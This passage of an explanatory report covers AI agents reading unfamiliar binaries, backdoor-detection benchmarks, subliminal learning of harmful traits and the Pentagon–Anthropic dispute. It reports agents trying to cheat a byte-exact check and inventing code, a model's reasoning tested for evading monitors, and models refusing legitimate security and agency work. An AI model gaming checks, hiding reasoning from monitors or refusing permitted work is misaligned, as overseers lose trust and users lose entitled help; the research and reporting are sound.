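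Some of the tools are already in use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and earned $830,000 in additional prizes. Operators benefit indirectly when a vendor uses a repaired library and ships an update, but they cannot run these tools on a vendor's binary.

### VET, CHESS, V-SPELLS and TRACTOR

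VET, announced in 2012, came closest to addressing operators' concern that equipment they buy might be malicious. DARPA proposed that analysts list the specific hidden behaviours a malicious device might have, then check the device's software and firmware for each. This makes the job manageable, but a device can pass every check and still do something that nobody thought to list.

The Cyber Grand Challenge had excluded people, so CHESS, which began in 2018, let them guide the automated tools. One product was MATE, which Galois released for free in 2022. It helps an analyst search for flaws in C and C++ programs, but it needs the source code.

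Two programmes aimed to replace old code. V-SPELLS, from 2020, was to help developers swap one part of a large program for a new, verified part that works with the rest. Developers first have to recover what the old part does, including any behaviour that other parts rely on. TRACTOR, announced in 2024, aims to translate C automatically into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. A faithful translation would remove some security flaws but keep the program's logic, so a program written to open a valve in 2031 would still open it.

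DARPA's descriptions of VET, CHESS and V-SPELLS list the programmes' aims but no success rates, and it is hard to tell how many operators used the results. TRACTOR was still a research effort in 2026.

### Ten programmes and an unmet need

In their joint report of January 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that DARPA had started ten programmes in twelve years on mathematically provable methods that support software understanding. They also wrote that operators lack adequate capabilities for understanding software. They did not name the ten programmes, but AMP would fit the description. The two contests fit it poorly, because their competitors demonstrated flaws with inputs that triggered them and mostly checked repairs by testing.

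DARPA's announcement of the joint report by CISA and other agencies seems to make the contradiction worse. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for this research, said in it that tools already exist to greatly reduce the number of software vulnerabilities. But reducing vulnerabilities is a different task from telling operators what their software can do, and much of it happens while developers are still writing the code. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, engineers rebuilt parts of an unmanned helicopter's software with mathematical proofs, and hired attackers who already controlled one part of the system could not reach the flight controls. That is a strong result for building new systems, but it doesn't help operators find out what their existing software can do.

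The programmes also aimed to show that a method was viable, which falls far short of giving operators something they can use. Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five critical-infrastructure organisations. A better algorithm would not solve the problems it met: some operators didn't see how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted it but couldn't get permission.

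So both of the joint report's statements can be true. It is harder to judge whether they justify more spending, as the agencies argue. Ten programmes left operators without the capability, perhaps because the work was too small and scattered, or perhaps because the approach doesn't suit finished binaries. Published success rates would help to distinguish these explanations, but DARPA has released almost none for AMP and ReMath, the two programmes closest to an operator's situation.

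### Why the tools did not add up

Sandia's research roadmap favours the first explanation. Ghormley and colleagues express the difficulty as a formula:

A = f(P, Q, R)

A is the analysis tool, P is the kind of program, Q is the question, and R is the resources available, such as time and computers. A change in P, Q or R can call for a different tool. Someone opening a file on a laptop wants to know within seconds whether it contains familiar malware. A defence agency looking for a skilled intruder's additions to the same file might run a thousand processors for weeks, so neither could use the other's tool.

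Trail of Bits came second in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with a system for finding flaws in source code. The company later took on a similar task, looking for flaws in medical devices, but the devices' firmware came as binaries, and the company had to build an entirely new system, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Ghormley and colleagues also compare an analysis to a chain. To follow a pressure reading to a valve, a tool needs accurate models of the processor's instructions, the memory, the operating system, the libraries and the sensor itself. If one model is poor, the analysis can fail, and improving the others won't help. Experts can't currently measure which link is the weakest. DARPA's contests avoided part of this problem, because DECREE had only seven system calls, which left almost no operating system to model, and the 2025 harnesses marked out the part of each program to examine.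 A tool that performs well under these conditions may still fail on a real controller.

According to the roadmap, developers make matters worse by building each tool as a single block, so the next team can't extract and reuse a good component. Building a new tool for every combination of program, question and resources would be too expensive. The roadmap instead proposes a stock of components that analysts can choose, assemble and adjust for each job over several attempts.

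The components must interpret the data in the same way, as well as exchange files. If one component reads a pressure as a signed number and the next reads it as unsigned, they will run together without reporting an error and can give a wrong answer.

DARPA's programmes provide some evidence that reuse is possible. Two of the AMP tools and PERFUME extend Ghidra, while another AMP tool, Patcherex, works with angr. Ghormley and colleagues accept that a few reusable tools exist but think they fall far short of what is needed. They call it an assumption that components can be combined reliably, and want researchers to test it before most of the other work. Their roadmap doesn't include timescales or costs, so a government deciding whether to fund it cannot yet compare the cost of a shared set of components with that of continuing to commission separate tools.

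## How much of an unknown binary can AI agents now read?

The strongest AI agents can now answer hard questions about an unfamiliar program of about 17,000 lines, often for less than $20. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. An agent that can run Ghidra, a debugger and a symbolic-execution tool can choose and combine them for each job, which is some of the work that Sandia's roadmap left to analysts.

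### From a function to an answer

Suppose an operator asks whether anything in the valve controller depends on the date. The agent has Ghidra decompile the valve function shown earlier, follows its callers until it finds that the number compared with 2031 comes from the clock, and renames that input `year`. The agent now hypothesizes that the valve opens in 2031 at any pressure, and can test this by running the function in an emulator with a pressure of 50 and different years. If the function also made the call to open the valve in 2032, the agent would have missed a condition and have to go back to the code.

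Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, followed a similar path in an experiment by the company Quesma. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave the free web server lighttpd a backdoor, a function that runs any command an outsider puts in an undocumented part of a web request. The agent searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each file uses, noticed one that starts other programs, traced it to its caller, decompiled the caller and checked that the server really uses it. It found the backdoor within five minutes. It was also lucky that the name `li_check_debug_header` had survived compilation, because it treated "debug header" as a warning sign.

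### SRE-Bench

An agent may do well on a famous program because it saw the source code during training. To rule this out, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, spent more than 5,000 hours of expert time writing 19 unpublished programs, which average about 16,900 lines. The researchers compiled them with and without optimisation, names and protection against analysis, producing 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks, making 1,572 in all, and software grades every answer. An agent solves a binary only if it completes all six tasks.

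The researchers also checked whether all this work was necessary. They changed about 200 lines of gzip, a well-known free compression program, and two OpenAI models recovered the altered file format from every version of the binary, each time for under $3 and in about ten minutes. A new compressor of only 1,100 lines was just as easy. But on the benchmark's full-sized compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and the older GPT-5.5 solved three, at roughly 10 to 30 times the cost. Operators can therefore expect an agent to do better on the parts of a product that come from public libraries than on the vendor's own code.

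Spence and colleagues ran the agents in two settings. In the public setting, they used the models as customers get them, with safeguards against misuse, and stopped each run after 500 steps or six hours. In the unconstrained setting, they ran OpenAI and Anthropic models in their makers' own agent software with no safeguards or spending limit, and gave most of these models four attempts at each binary.

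| Model | Public: solved, of graded runs | Public: solved, of all 262 | Unconstrained: one attempt | Unconstrained: within four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% (149 of 181) | 56.9% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% (80 of 254) | 30.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% (60 of 223) | 22.9% | not tested | not tested |

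The two settings can't be compared directly because their safeguards, limits and surrounding software all differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises from 31.5 to 55.8 per cent when all three change together. The graded runs also differ. In the public setting, GPT-6 Astra often refused to continue on safety grounds, and none of its runs on games or firmware could be graded. Its score of 82.3 per cent therefore excludes games, which proved to be its hardest category.

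OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, compares Astra's 88.0 per cent with 12.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The lower figure matches Opus 5's score in the public setting, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Percentages also depend on how unfinished runs are counted. Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, the public leaderboard, counts them as failures, whereas Spence and colleagues leave them out.

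Some failures had little to do with reading the binary. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded the malware tasks, Opus 5.5's overall score rose from 76.3 to 82.1 per cent. Letting a model reason for longer made a bigger difference. With one attempt at each binary, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 55.8 per cent at maximum.

#### Four answers and no answer key

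Astra's 99.2 per cent means that at least one of its four attempts was right for 260 of the 262 binaries. The researchers could tell which attempts were right because they had the answers. All four were right on 191 binaries, but on 69 some were right and some wrong. On 13 of those 69, only one attempt was right, so a majority vote could easily pick a wrong answer.

An operator would have to choose among the agent's attempts without an answer key. Suppose the agent concludes in one attempt that the valve opens in 2031, and in another that the date has no effect. The operator can check the first answer by setting the clock to 2031 and watching the valve, but no single test would confirm the second. Spence and colleagues did not test whether an agent could choose the best of its own attempts, so 88.0 per cent is the more relevant figure for someone who needs one reliable answer.

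#### Looking for hidden behaviour

The tasks vary by type of program, and some resemble an operator's questions more than others. These are the average scores for one attempt in the unconstrained setting.

| Program | What the agent had to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network client | Work out a secret protocol and talk to a live server | 95% | 90% |
| File compressor | Write a decoder for the files it produces | over 99% | over 99% |
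| Imitation malware | Remove its effects without damaging other data | 88% | 84% |
| Firmware | Take control of a simulated chip | 100% | 100% |
| Game | Trigger six behaviours that never occur in normal play | 68% | 54% |

The game tasks come closest to a mission question about hidden functions, and both models were least reliable on them. The games written in Rust were harder still, and Astra fully solved them in only 36 per cent of attempts. The agents also knew that there was something to find, whereas an operator who asks whether a crane has a kill switch doesn't know if there is one. An agent that had found five of the six hidden behaviours would have no obvious sign that one was missing.

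SRE-Bench contains no industrial or military legacy code. Its firmware runs on a fictional chip, and its largest program has about 29,000 lines, whereas many real systems have hundreds of thousands or millions. The benchmark can't show how well an agent would cope with a 1980s controller, an obscure processor or a weapon's complete software.

#### Names, optimisation and protection

Optimisation, which makes binaries harder for people to read, made almost no difference to the scores of the four strongest models in the public setting. Removing names hurt most of the models more than optimisation did, and the four weakest lost between 50 and 71 per cent of their score. Those four had evidently relied heavily on the names. A buyer who tests an agent on a program with its names intact may therefore misjudge how it will perform on a vendor's stripped binary.

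The researchers ran into the same problem while building the benchmark. An early version of one program still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour, and an agent found the behaviour by searching for text, without analysing any code. They removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

But the strongest models depend much less on names. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10 to 15 per cent of their scores without them. Astra did about equally well with and without names, averaging 5.39 tasks out of six in one case and 5.36 in the other.

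The models differed more on deliberately protected programs. A protected program in SRE-Bench stays encrypted until it runs, and its decryption key depends partly on whether a debugger is attached, so an analyst who uses one may get meaningless code. Protection reduced the number of tasks Fable 5.1 completed from 5.33 to 0.32, and the number GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 4.69 to 2.50. Astra's total fell by only 0.10, although each completed task cost about 1.5 times as much. The researchers also put notices in programs asking AI agents not to analyse them. Capable agents recognised within one step that the notices did nothing, and in one version the notices helped reveal where the protected code was.

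### False alarms

Quesma's benchmark, BinaryAudit, includes clean programs as well as programs with planted backdoors, because an agent that reports a backdoor in every program would never miss one but would be useless to an operator. Grabowski and colleagues altered free network software such as web and login servers, removed the names and gave agents the decompilers Ghidra and Radare2. To pass most of the detection tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. The backdoors were simple enough for a skilled person to spot fairly easily.

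Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports results for 26 models on 33 tasks. The best model found 49 per cent of the backdoors. Across all the models, 28 per cent of the tests on clean programs ended in a false alarm. In one of these, Google's Gemini 3 Pro claimed to find a backdoor in the code that reads a server's start-up options, and explained how an attacker could use it. The source code showed that the program only checked the option and read it as a number.

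Most programs are clean, so even a moderate false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 programs, one of which has a backdoor. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean programs. At those rates it would raise about 170 false alarms and have about an even chance of flagging the program with the backdoor. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46 per cent of the backdoors with no false alarms. But Grabowski and colleagues want a practical scanner to wrongly flag fewer than one clean program in 100,000, and a benchmark of 33 tasks is far too small to show that a model meets that standard.

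Knowing the public version of a program made the altered gzip easy, but it can also mislead an agent, as it did with dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses to devices. The researchers altered dnsmasq to run commands contained in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it started a command shell, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts and moved on without checking where the commands came from.

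The newest models in BinaryAudit's results date from early 2026. Given how far Astra outperformed earlier models on SRE-Bench, today's best models would probably find many more of the backdoors. It is harder to predict whether they would also raise fewer false alarms, because SRE-Bench has no clean programs on which to test this.

### A check that doesn't trust the agent

Agents can also produce code that looks right but isn't. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes using them for three months to reconstruct the source code of a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) Three agents decompiled the game while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month they had covered about 80 per cent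 of the game. It started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, so the team assumed the code was good.

The agents' code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. They had given functions the wrong inputs, mixed up the layout of data, invented some logic and left out logic they judged unnecessary. The reviewing agent missed much of this because it accepted the comments the other agents had written to justify their changes, and didn't compare the code with the original. The team also hadn't defined what counted as correct. They wanted to modernise the game as well as reconstruct it, so the reviewer couldn't easily tell an error from an improvement.

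The team then added an automatic check called byte-exact matching. An agent writes source code for one function, compiles it with the original developers' compiler and settings, and compares the result with the original machine code. In the valve function, an agent that mistook the limit of 80 for 81 would produce the byte 51 where the original has 50, and the check would fail. If every byte matches, the processor will carry out the same instructions, no matter how the agent arrived at the source code.

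At first Heumann's agents tried to cheat the check, according to Tom's Hardware. By October 2026 the reconstruction contained 99 per cent of the game's functions, and 83 per cent matched the original exactly. Some of the rest may still behave correctly, because different instructions can do the same thing, but the check can't confirm this. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions, or more than $200,000 without them.

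Matching suits agents because they can keep trying without a person to grade each attempt. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes an agent working on a 1999 Nintendo game. The agent takes one function, tries to match it, saves the result if the whole program still builds, and moves on after about ten attempts without progress. In a short trial, Claude Opus matched five of seven functions that had been too difficult for an earlier model. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that one group of hobbyists had closed because AI had made their work too easy. The recent run of reconstructed games is not due to agents alone, though. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of them.

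An operator can use this check only with the right compiler and settings, and the vendor of an old controller may have lost both. The alternative is to run the original and the reconstruction on the same inputs and compare their outputs, which brings back the limits of testing, because the two could agree on every input tried and still differ in 2031. (A trained network has no source code to recompile, so a reading of its weights needs some other check.)

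### What a perfect match leaves out

An agent can recover a program's behaviour correctly, and a byte-exact match can confirm it, without anyone knowing why the program behaves that way. If the agent names the valve function's second input `part_number` instead of `year`, the nineteen bytes still match because compilers discard names. They also discard comments, so the match can't reveal a false one, such as a comment describing the 2031 condition as an approved maintenance test.

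People who reconstruct games want more than matching bytes. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes Lewis's view that good code should also look like something a developer of the period could plausibly have written. This requires a judgement about the author that no compiler can make. In *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents*, the system accepts a change only if it measurably improves the match, but people are still responsible for style, legality and final review.

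The difference matters when an agent finds something odd. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes how an agent found a hidden feature in a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, apparently unnoticed for 25 years. Players can trigger the feature to confirm it exists, and because it's in a game, they can safely assume it's a joke. A hidden feature in a protective relay could be a factory test, a forgotten experiment or sabotage. As with the Contec monitor, the operator would need evidence from outside the binary to determine which it was, such as a manual, a contract or someone who worked on it.

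### Who ends up understanding the program?

An organisation could end up with an accurate description of its software that none of its staff has absorbed. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues surveyed 153 reverse engineers who had used language models and then recorded 48 of them at work. Half of the 48 were novices and half were experts. Each analysed two programs of about 450 lines, one with a model's help and one without, and wrote an explanation of each program. The researchers scored the explanations and divided the scores by the time taken.

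With a model's help, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98 per cent, to roughly the experts' level. The experts' rate barely changed. The model helped them analyse standard algorithms faster, but they took longer on custom code, which operators of specialised equipment most need to understand. Three participants reported a nonexistent security flaw because the model had suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved.

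Participants who worked out more names, types and comments themselves tended to understand the program better, but the number supplied by the model had no such link with understanding. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name helps because it forces people to commit to an idea of what the code does, though better analysts may just name more things.

The models in the study were from the GPT-4o generation and mostly explained one function at a time on request, so the results don't show how much an expert would gain from a current agent. But the finding about names may matter more now, because an agent can deliver a whole program with every function named, and the staff who receive it may be no closer to what Naur called a theory of the program.

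### Attackers can read binaries too

Withholding source code has not kept attackers out. Spence and colleagues report that 46.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities CISA lists as exploited in real attacks are in products from vendors that don't release their source. Agents reduce the time and skill needed to study such products, so an operator can no longer count on an old binary being too tedious for an intruder to read.

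OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capabilities as "Critical" under its own safety framework and acknowledges that they help people exploit weaknesses as well as repair them. It launched the model with safeguards that make it refuse the more advanced security tasks, and planned to relax them for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. The safeguards also hinder legitimate work. SRE-Bench's tasks don't involve attacking anyone's system, yet Astra produced no gradable result for 81 of the 262 binaries, so a water company investigating its own pump controller could meet the same refusals.

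Defence organisations often can't send a sensitive binary to an outside company's computers. They could run a model on their own computers, but the models from two Chinese developers that usually publish their models' weights did badly in the public setting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved two of the 262 binaries and GLM-5.2 solved none. Until better models can be run privately, the organisations with the most sensitive binaries may get the least help, unless they can arrange special access to the strongest models.

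### An opaque reader

The agent that reads the binary is a neural network whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its written reasoning offers some insight, but when OpenAI explicitly asked models to evade monitoring in tests, it found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributed this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. It also found that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require, and analysing a large binary would often be a complex task.

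An operator doesn't have to trust the agent when a test or a compiler confirms its finding. But if the agent reports that nothing in the program depends on the date, the operator has to trust that it found every relevant function and followed each one correctly. A second model could repeat the search, though it might make the same mistakes. For a program that can't stop safely, the operator would want a proof covering every possible input, or at least an engineer who has traced each use of the clock.

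## How do neural networks enter these systems, and what do their new owners know about them?

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Open's *The Claude War* reports that the Pentagon wanted AI agents for military, intelligence and administrative work. An organisation can also acquire a neural network without buying a vendor's model, by downloading one, receiving one inside another product or adapting an existing one.

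### Four routes

| Route | What the new owner usually holds | What the new owner usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading an open-weight model | The weights, the architecture, a licence, and the developer's description and test scores | The training data and much of the training procedure |
| Using a vendor's hosted model | A contract, documentation, test scores and the chance to try inputs | The weights, the training data and procedure, and often a say in when the version changes |
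| Buying a product with a network inside | The product and its manual | Often the network's name, version and separate test scores |
| Adapting an existing model | The new weights, and the data and settings used to adapt it | Whatever was missing for the original |

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. Other agencies used the commercial version, which in 2025 refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals like these are easy to notice, but a user may never spot an answer that is slightly worse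 than it should be.

Defence contractors also sell government agencies products that include Claude or that the contractors built with its help. An agency using such a product may have no direct contract with Anthropic.

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, took the fourth route in 2025. It started with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published, and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. If the model gives a strange answer about first aid, EdgeRunner can search those records but not the original model's training data, because OpenAI hasn't published it.

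This further training is called fine-tuning. Developers can also merge related models, in the simplest case by averaging their weights, so that 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.5. They can compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. Cutting each weight from sixteen bits to four shrinks a sixteen-gigabyte file to about four gigabytes, but leaves each weight only sixteen possible levels. Distillation, another kind of compression, trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. All these methods produce a new model, and the original's test scores are only a rough guide to how it will behave.

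### No source code to lose

Unlike a weight file, a binary is compiled from source code that people can read. The valve controller's source code may survive on an old backup disk, and a customer can require the vendor to deposit a copy with a third party in case the vendor goes out of business.

A similar deposit for a neural network would contain the training data, the training program and its settings. With these, the owner of a vehicle-spotting network could check whether the training photographs included any snow, or pay to train the network again. But the deposit would contain no description of what the network does with a photograph of a tank in snow.

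The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, makes something like this deposit publicly by releasing the training data and code for its OLMo language models along with the weights. Researchers can search the data for text that resembles a model's answer, which the owners of most models can't do. OLMo's developers still have to run experiments to find out how the models work.

Developers usually know more than their customers because they have watched earlier versions fail. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the limits he proposed on Claude's use came from the company's knowledge of its models' behaviour, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A developer can pass on some of this knowledge in documentation, but can lose the rest when staff leave, as Naur's programmers did. Naur's programmers, however, could explain why they had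 written each part of their compiler, whereas Anthropic's staff learned about Claude largely by training and testing it.

### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train one model on text that another has generated. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that this text can still be unsafe after an owner has read it and removed anything suspicious.

Researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

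Harmful traits could spread in the same way. Another teacher had learned to give malicious answers after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the control groups. Neither people nor AI classifiers could reliably detect the traits in the data.

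The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A toy network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Its output is w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the inputs. Suppose the teacher starts with weights of 1 and 1, and learning a trait changes them to 1.2 and 1.1. The input a = 1, b = 0 reveals the trait, but the student is trained only on a = 1, b = 1, for which the teacher's output is 2.3. Training adjusts the student's weights until its output matches.

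| Student | Weights before | Weights after | Output on the unseen input (teacher: 1.20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 1, 1 | 1.15, 1.15 | rises from 1.00 to 1.15 |
| Different starting weights | 3, −1 | 3.15, −0.85 | rises from 3.00 to 3.15 |

Both students match the teacher on the input they saw. On the unseen input, the first has moved most of the way to the teacher's answer, while the second has moved further from it. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case. If a teacher is one very small training step away from the starting weights it shares with a student, and the student takes a small step towards imitating it, the student can't move away from the teacher overall, whatever inputs it trains on.

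They also demonstrated the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. A student learned to identify more than half of the digits correctly by imitating a teacher's responses to random noise, using only spare outputs that had nothing to do with digits. This student, too, had to share the teacher's starting weights.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. They traced most of the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens.

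*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut for fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, the correction might contain only 65,536 numbers. If this explanation is right, owners could avoid the problem by adjusting all the weights, but many choose LoRA because doing so costs too much. The explanation doesn't fit the digit experiment, which didn't use LoRA.

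These experiments do not measure how often unwanted traits spread in practice, and a preference for owls is very different from a planted fault in a targeting system. But they give owners a reason to ask which base model theirs was built on and which models wrote its training data. A contractor who fine-tunes gpt-oss on reports written by another version of gpt-oss meets the condition that both models share a base, and reading every report might not reveal an unwanted trait being passed on.

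### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An owner who knows a model's full ancestry still depends on whoever trains its next version. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been in court since March 2026 over how dangerous this dependence is.

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, officials demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated AI surveillance. After Anthropic refused a final demand in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The department's chief information officer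 ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

#### The Pentagon's argument

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, based on media reports in the court record.

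Supporters of the Pentagon also make an argument about democracy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a company embedded in military systems should not have a private veto over lawful operations.

#### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic responded that it has no such control. Its head of public-sector work testified that after the company supplies a model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to update it. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. This evidence comes from an interested party, but the government did not rebut it.

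The Pentagon then changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers went on to argue that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update.

#### Two courts, two answers

In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism of the government. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and news reports indicated that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's newer model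 Mythos in April.

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was meant for deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

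In response to Anthropic's evidence that it has no kill switch, the majority also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber", Bot Mutiny reports. Judge Gregory Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May, when he said everyone knew the department would need a different model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

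On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The appeals ruling stands in the meantime.

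#### What could stop a mission

The dispute over Anthropic's contractual ban on autonomous weapons conflates the contract with the model's weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company has no technical means of enforcing the ban on the Pentagon's systems, and removing it from the contract would not change Claude's weights. Claude could refuse a task during an operation only because of what it learned in training, and a model from a vendor that had agreed to every contract term could refuse for the same reason.

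The Pentagon can therefore reasonably ask which mission tasks the next version will refuse or do badly. Testing can provide part of the answer, because ordinary refusals tend to show up when testers try realistic tasks. It is much less likely to expose a fault that someone deliberately tied to a rare trigger, and this is true of every vendor's models. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with another company's model, it may get better contract terms, but it will know no more about how the model works. Using downloaded weights would let it refuse updates, but it would still inherit everything the developer trained into them.

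### What the rules require

Unlike the organisers of the 2023 workshop, CISA and its partners include AI systems in the scope of software understanding, alongside desktop programs and industrial equipment. They also list AI, formal methods and game theory among the disciplines that can help analysts. The wider scope suits operators better, because someone asking what a drone might attack needs an answer that covers both its ordinary code and its neural network. But it doesn't give experts in binaries a way to analyse a neural network's weights.

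Ghormley and colleagues want owners to seek technical evidence about how a program could behave before using it, and again whenever a new concern arises. US rules on AI mostly require something else.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by the NSA and allied agencies, advises organisations to check a model's digital signature or fingerprint, examine imported models in an isolated environment and scan them for malicious code. Such a scan can find ordinary program code hidden in a weight file, but it doesn't interpret the weights. The agencies' 2025 guidance on data security also recommends recording where training data came from and detecting changes to the data. This sensible advice mostly concerns provenance, meaning where something came from and who has altered it.

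Congress went somewhat further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI that covers tampering and attacks through suppliers. It also bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and requires a common framework for assessing the models the department uses. Such a framework can require evidence about a model's behaviour, which a signature can't provide, but testing a model doesn't explain how it works.

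The law behind the appeals ruling requires even less technical evidence. Before excluding a product, an agency head must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, but doesn't have to establish how the product works. Michael's memorandum mentioned possible backdoors, but Judge Lin found no explanation in the government's record of how one would work.

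Component lists for AI extend the software lists described earlier to models and datasets. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude shows why they are useful. An agency first has to know which products contain Claude, and in March the Department of Health and Human Services was telling its staff to "understand dependencies". With a complete list, staff could have identified those products in minutes. To help with subliminal learning, a list would also have to include any model that generated training data and that model's own base model.

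SPDX, a widely used format for listing software components, has had a section for AI since 2024. Suppliers can record a model's type, training, test results and known limitations. An optional field for methods that can explain the model's results is the closest the format comes to recording whether anyone understands the model. Suppliers can fill it in honestly only if such a method exists for their model.

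## Which program-analysis methods already work on neural networks?

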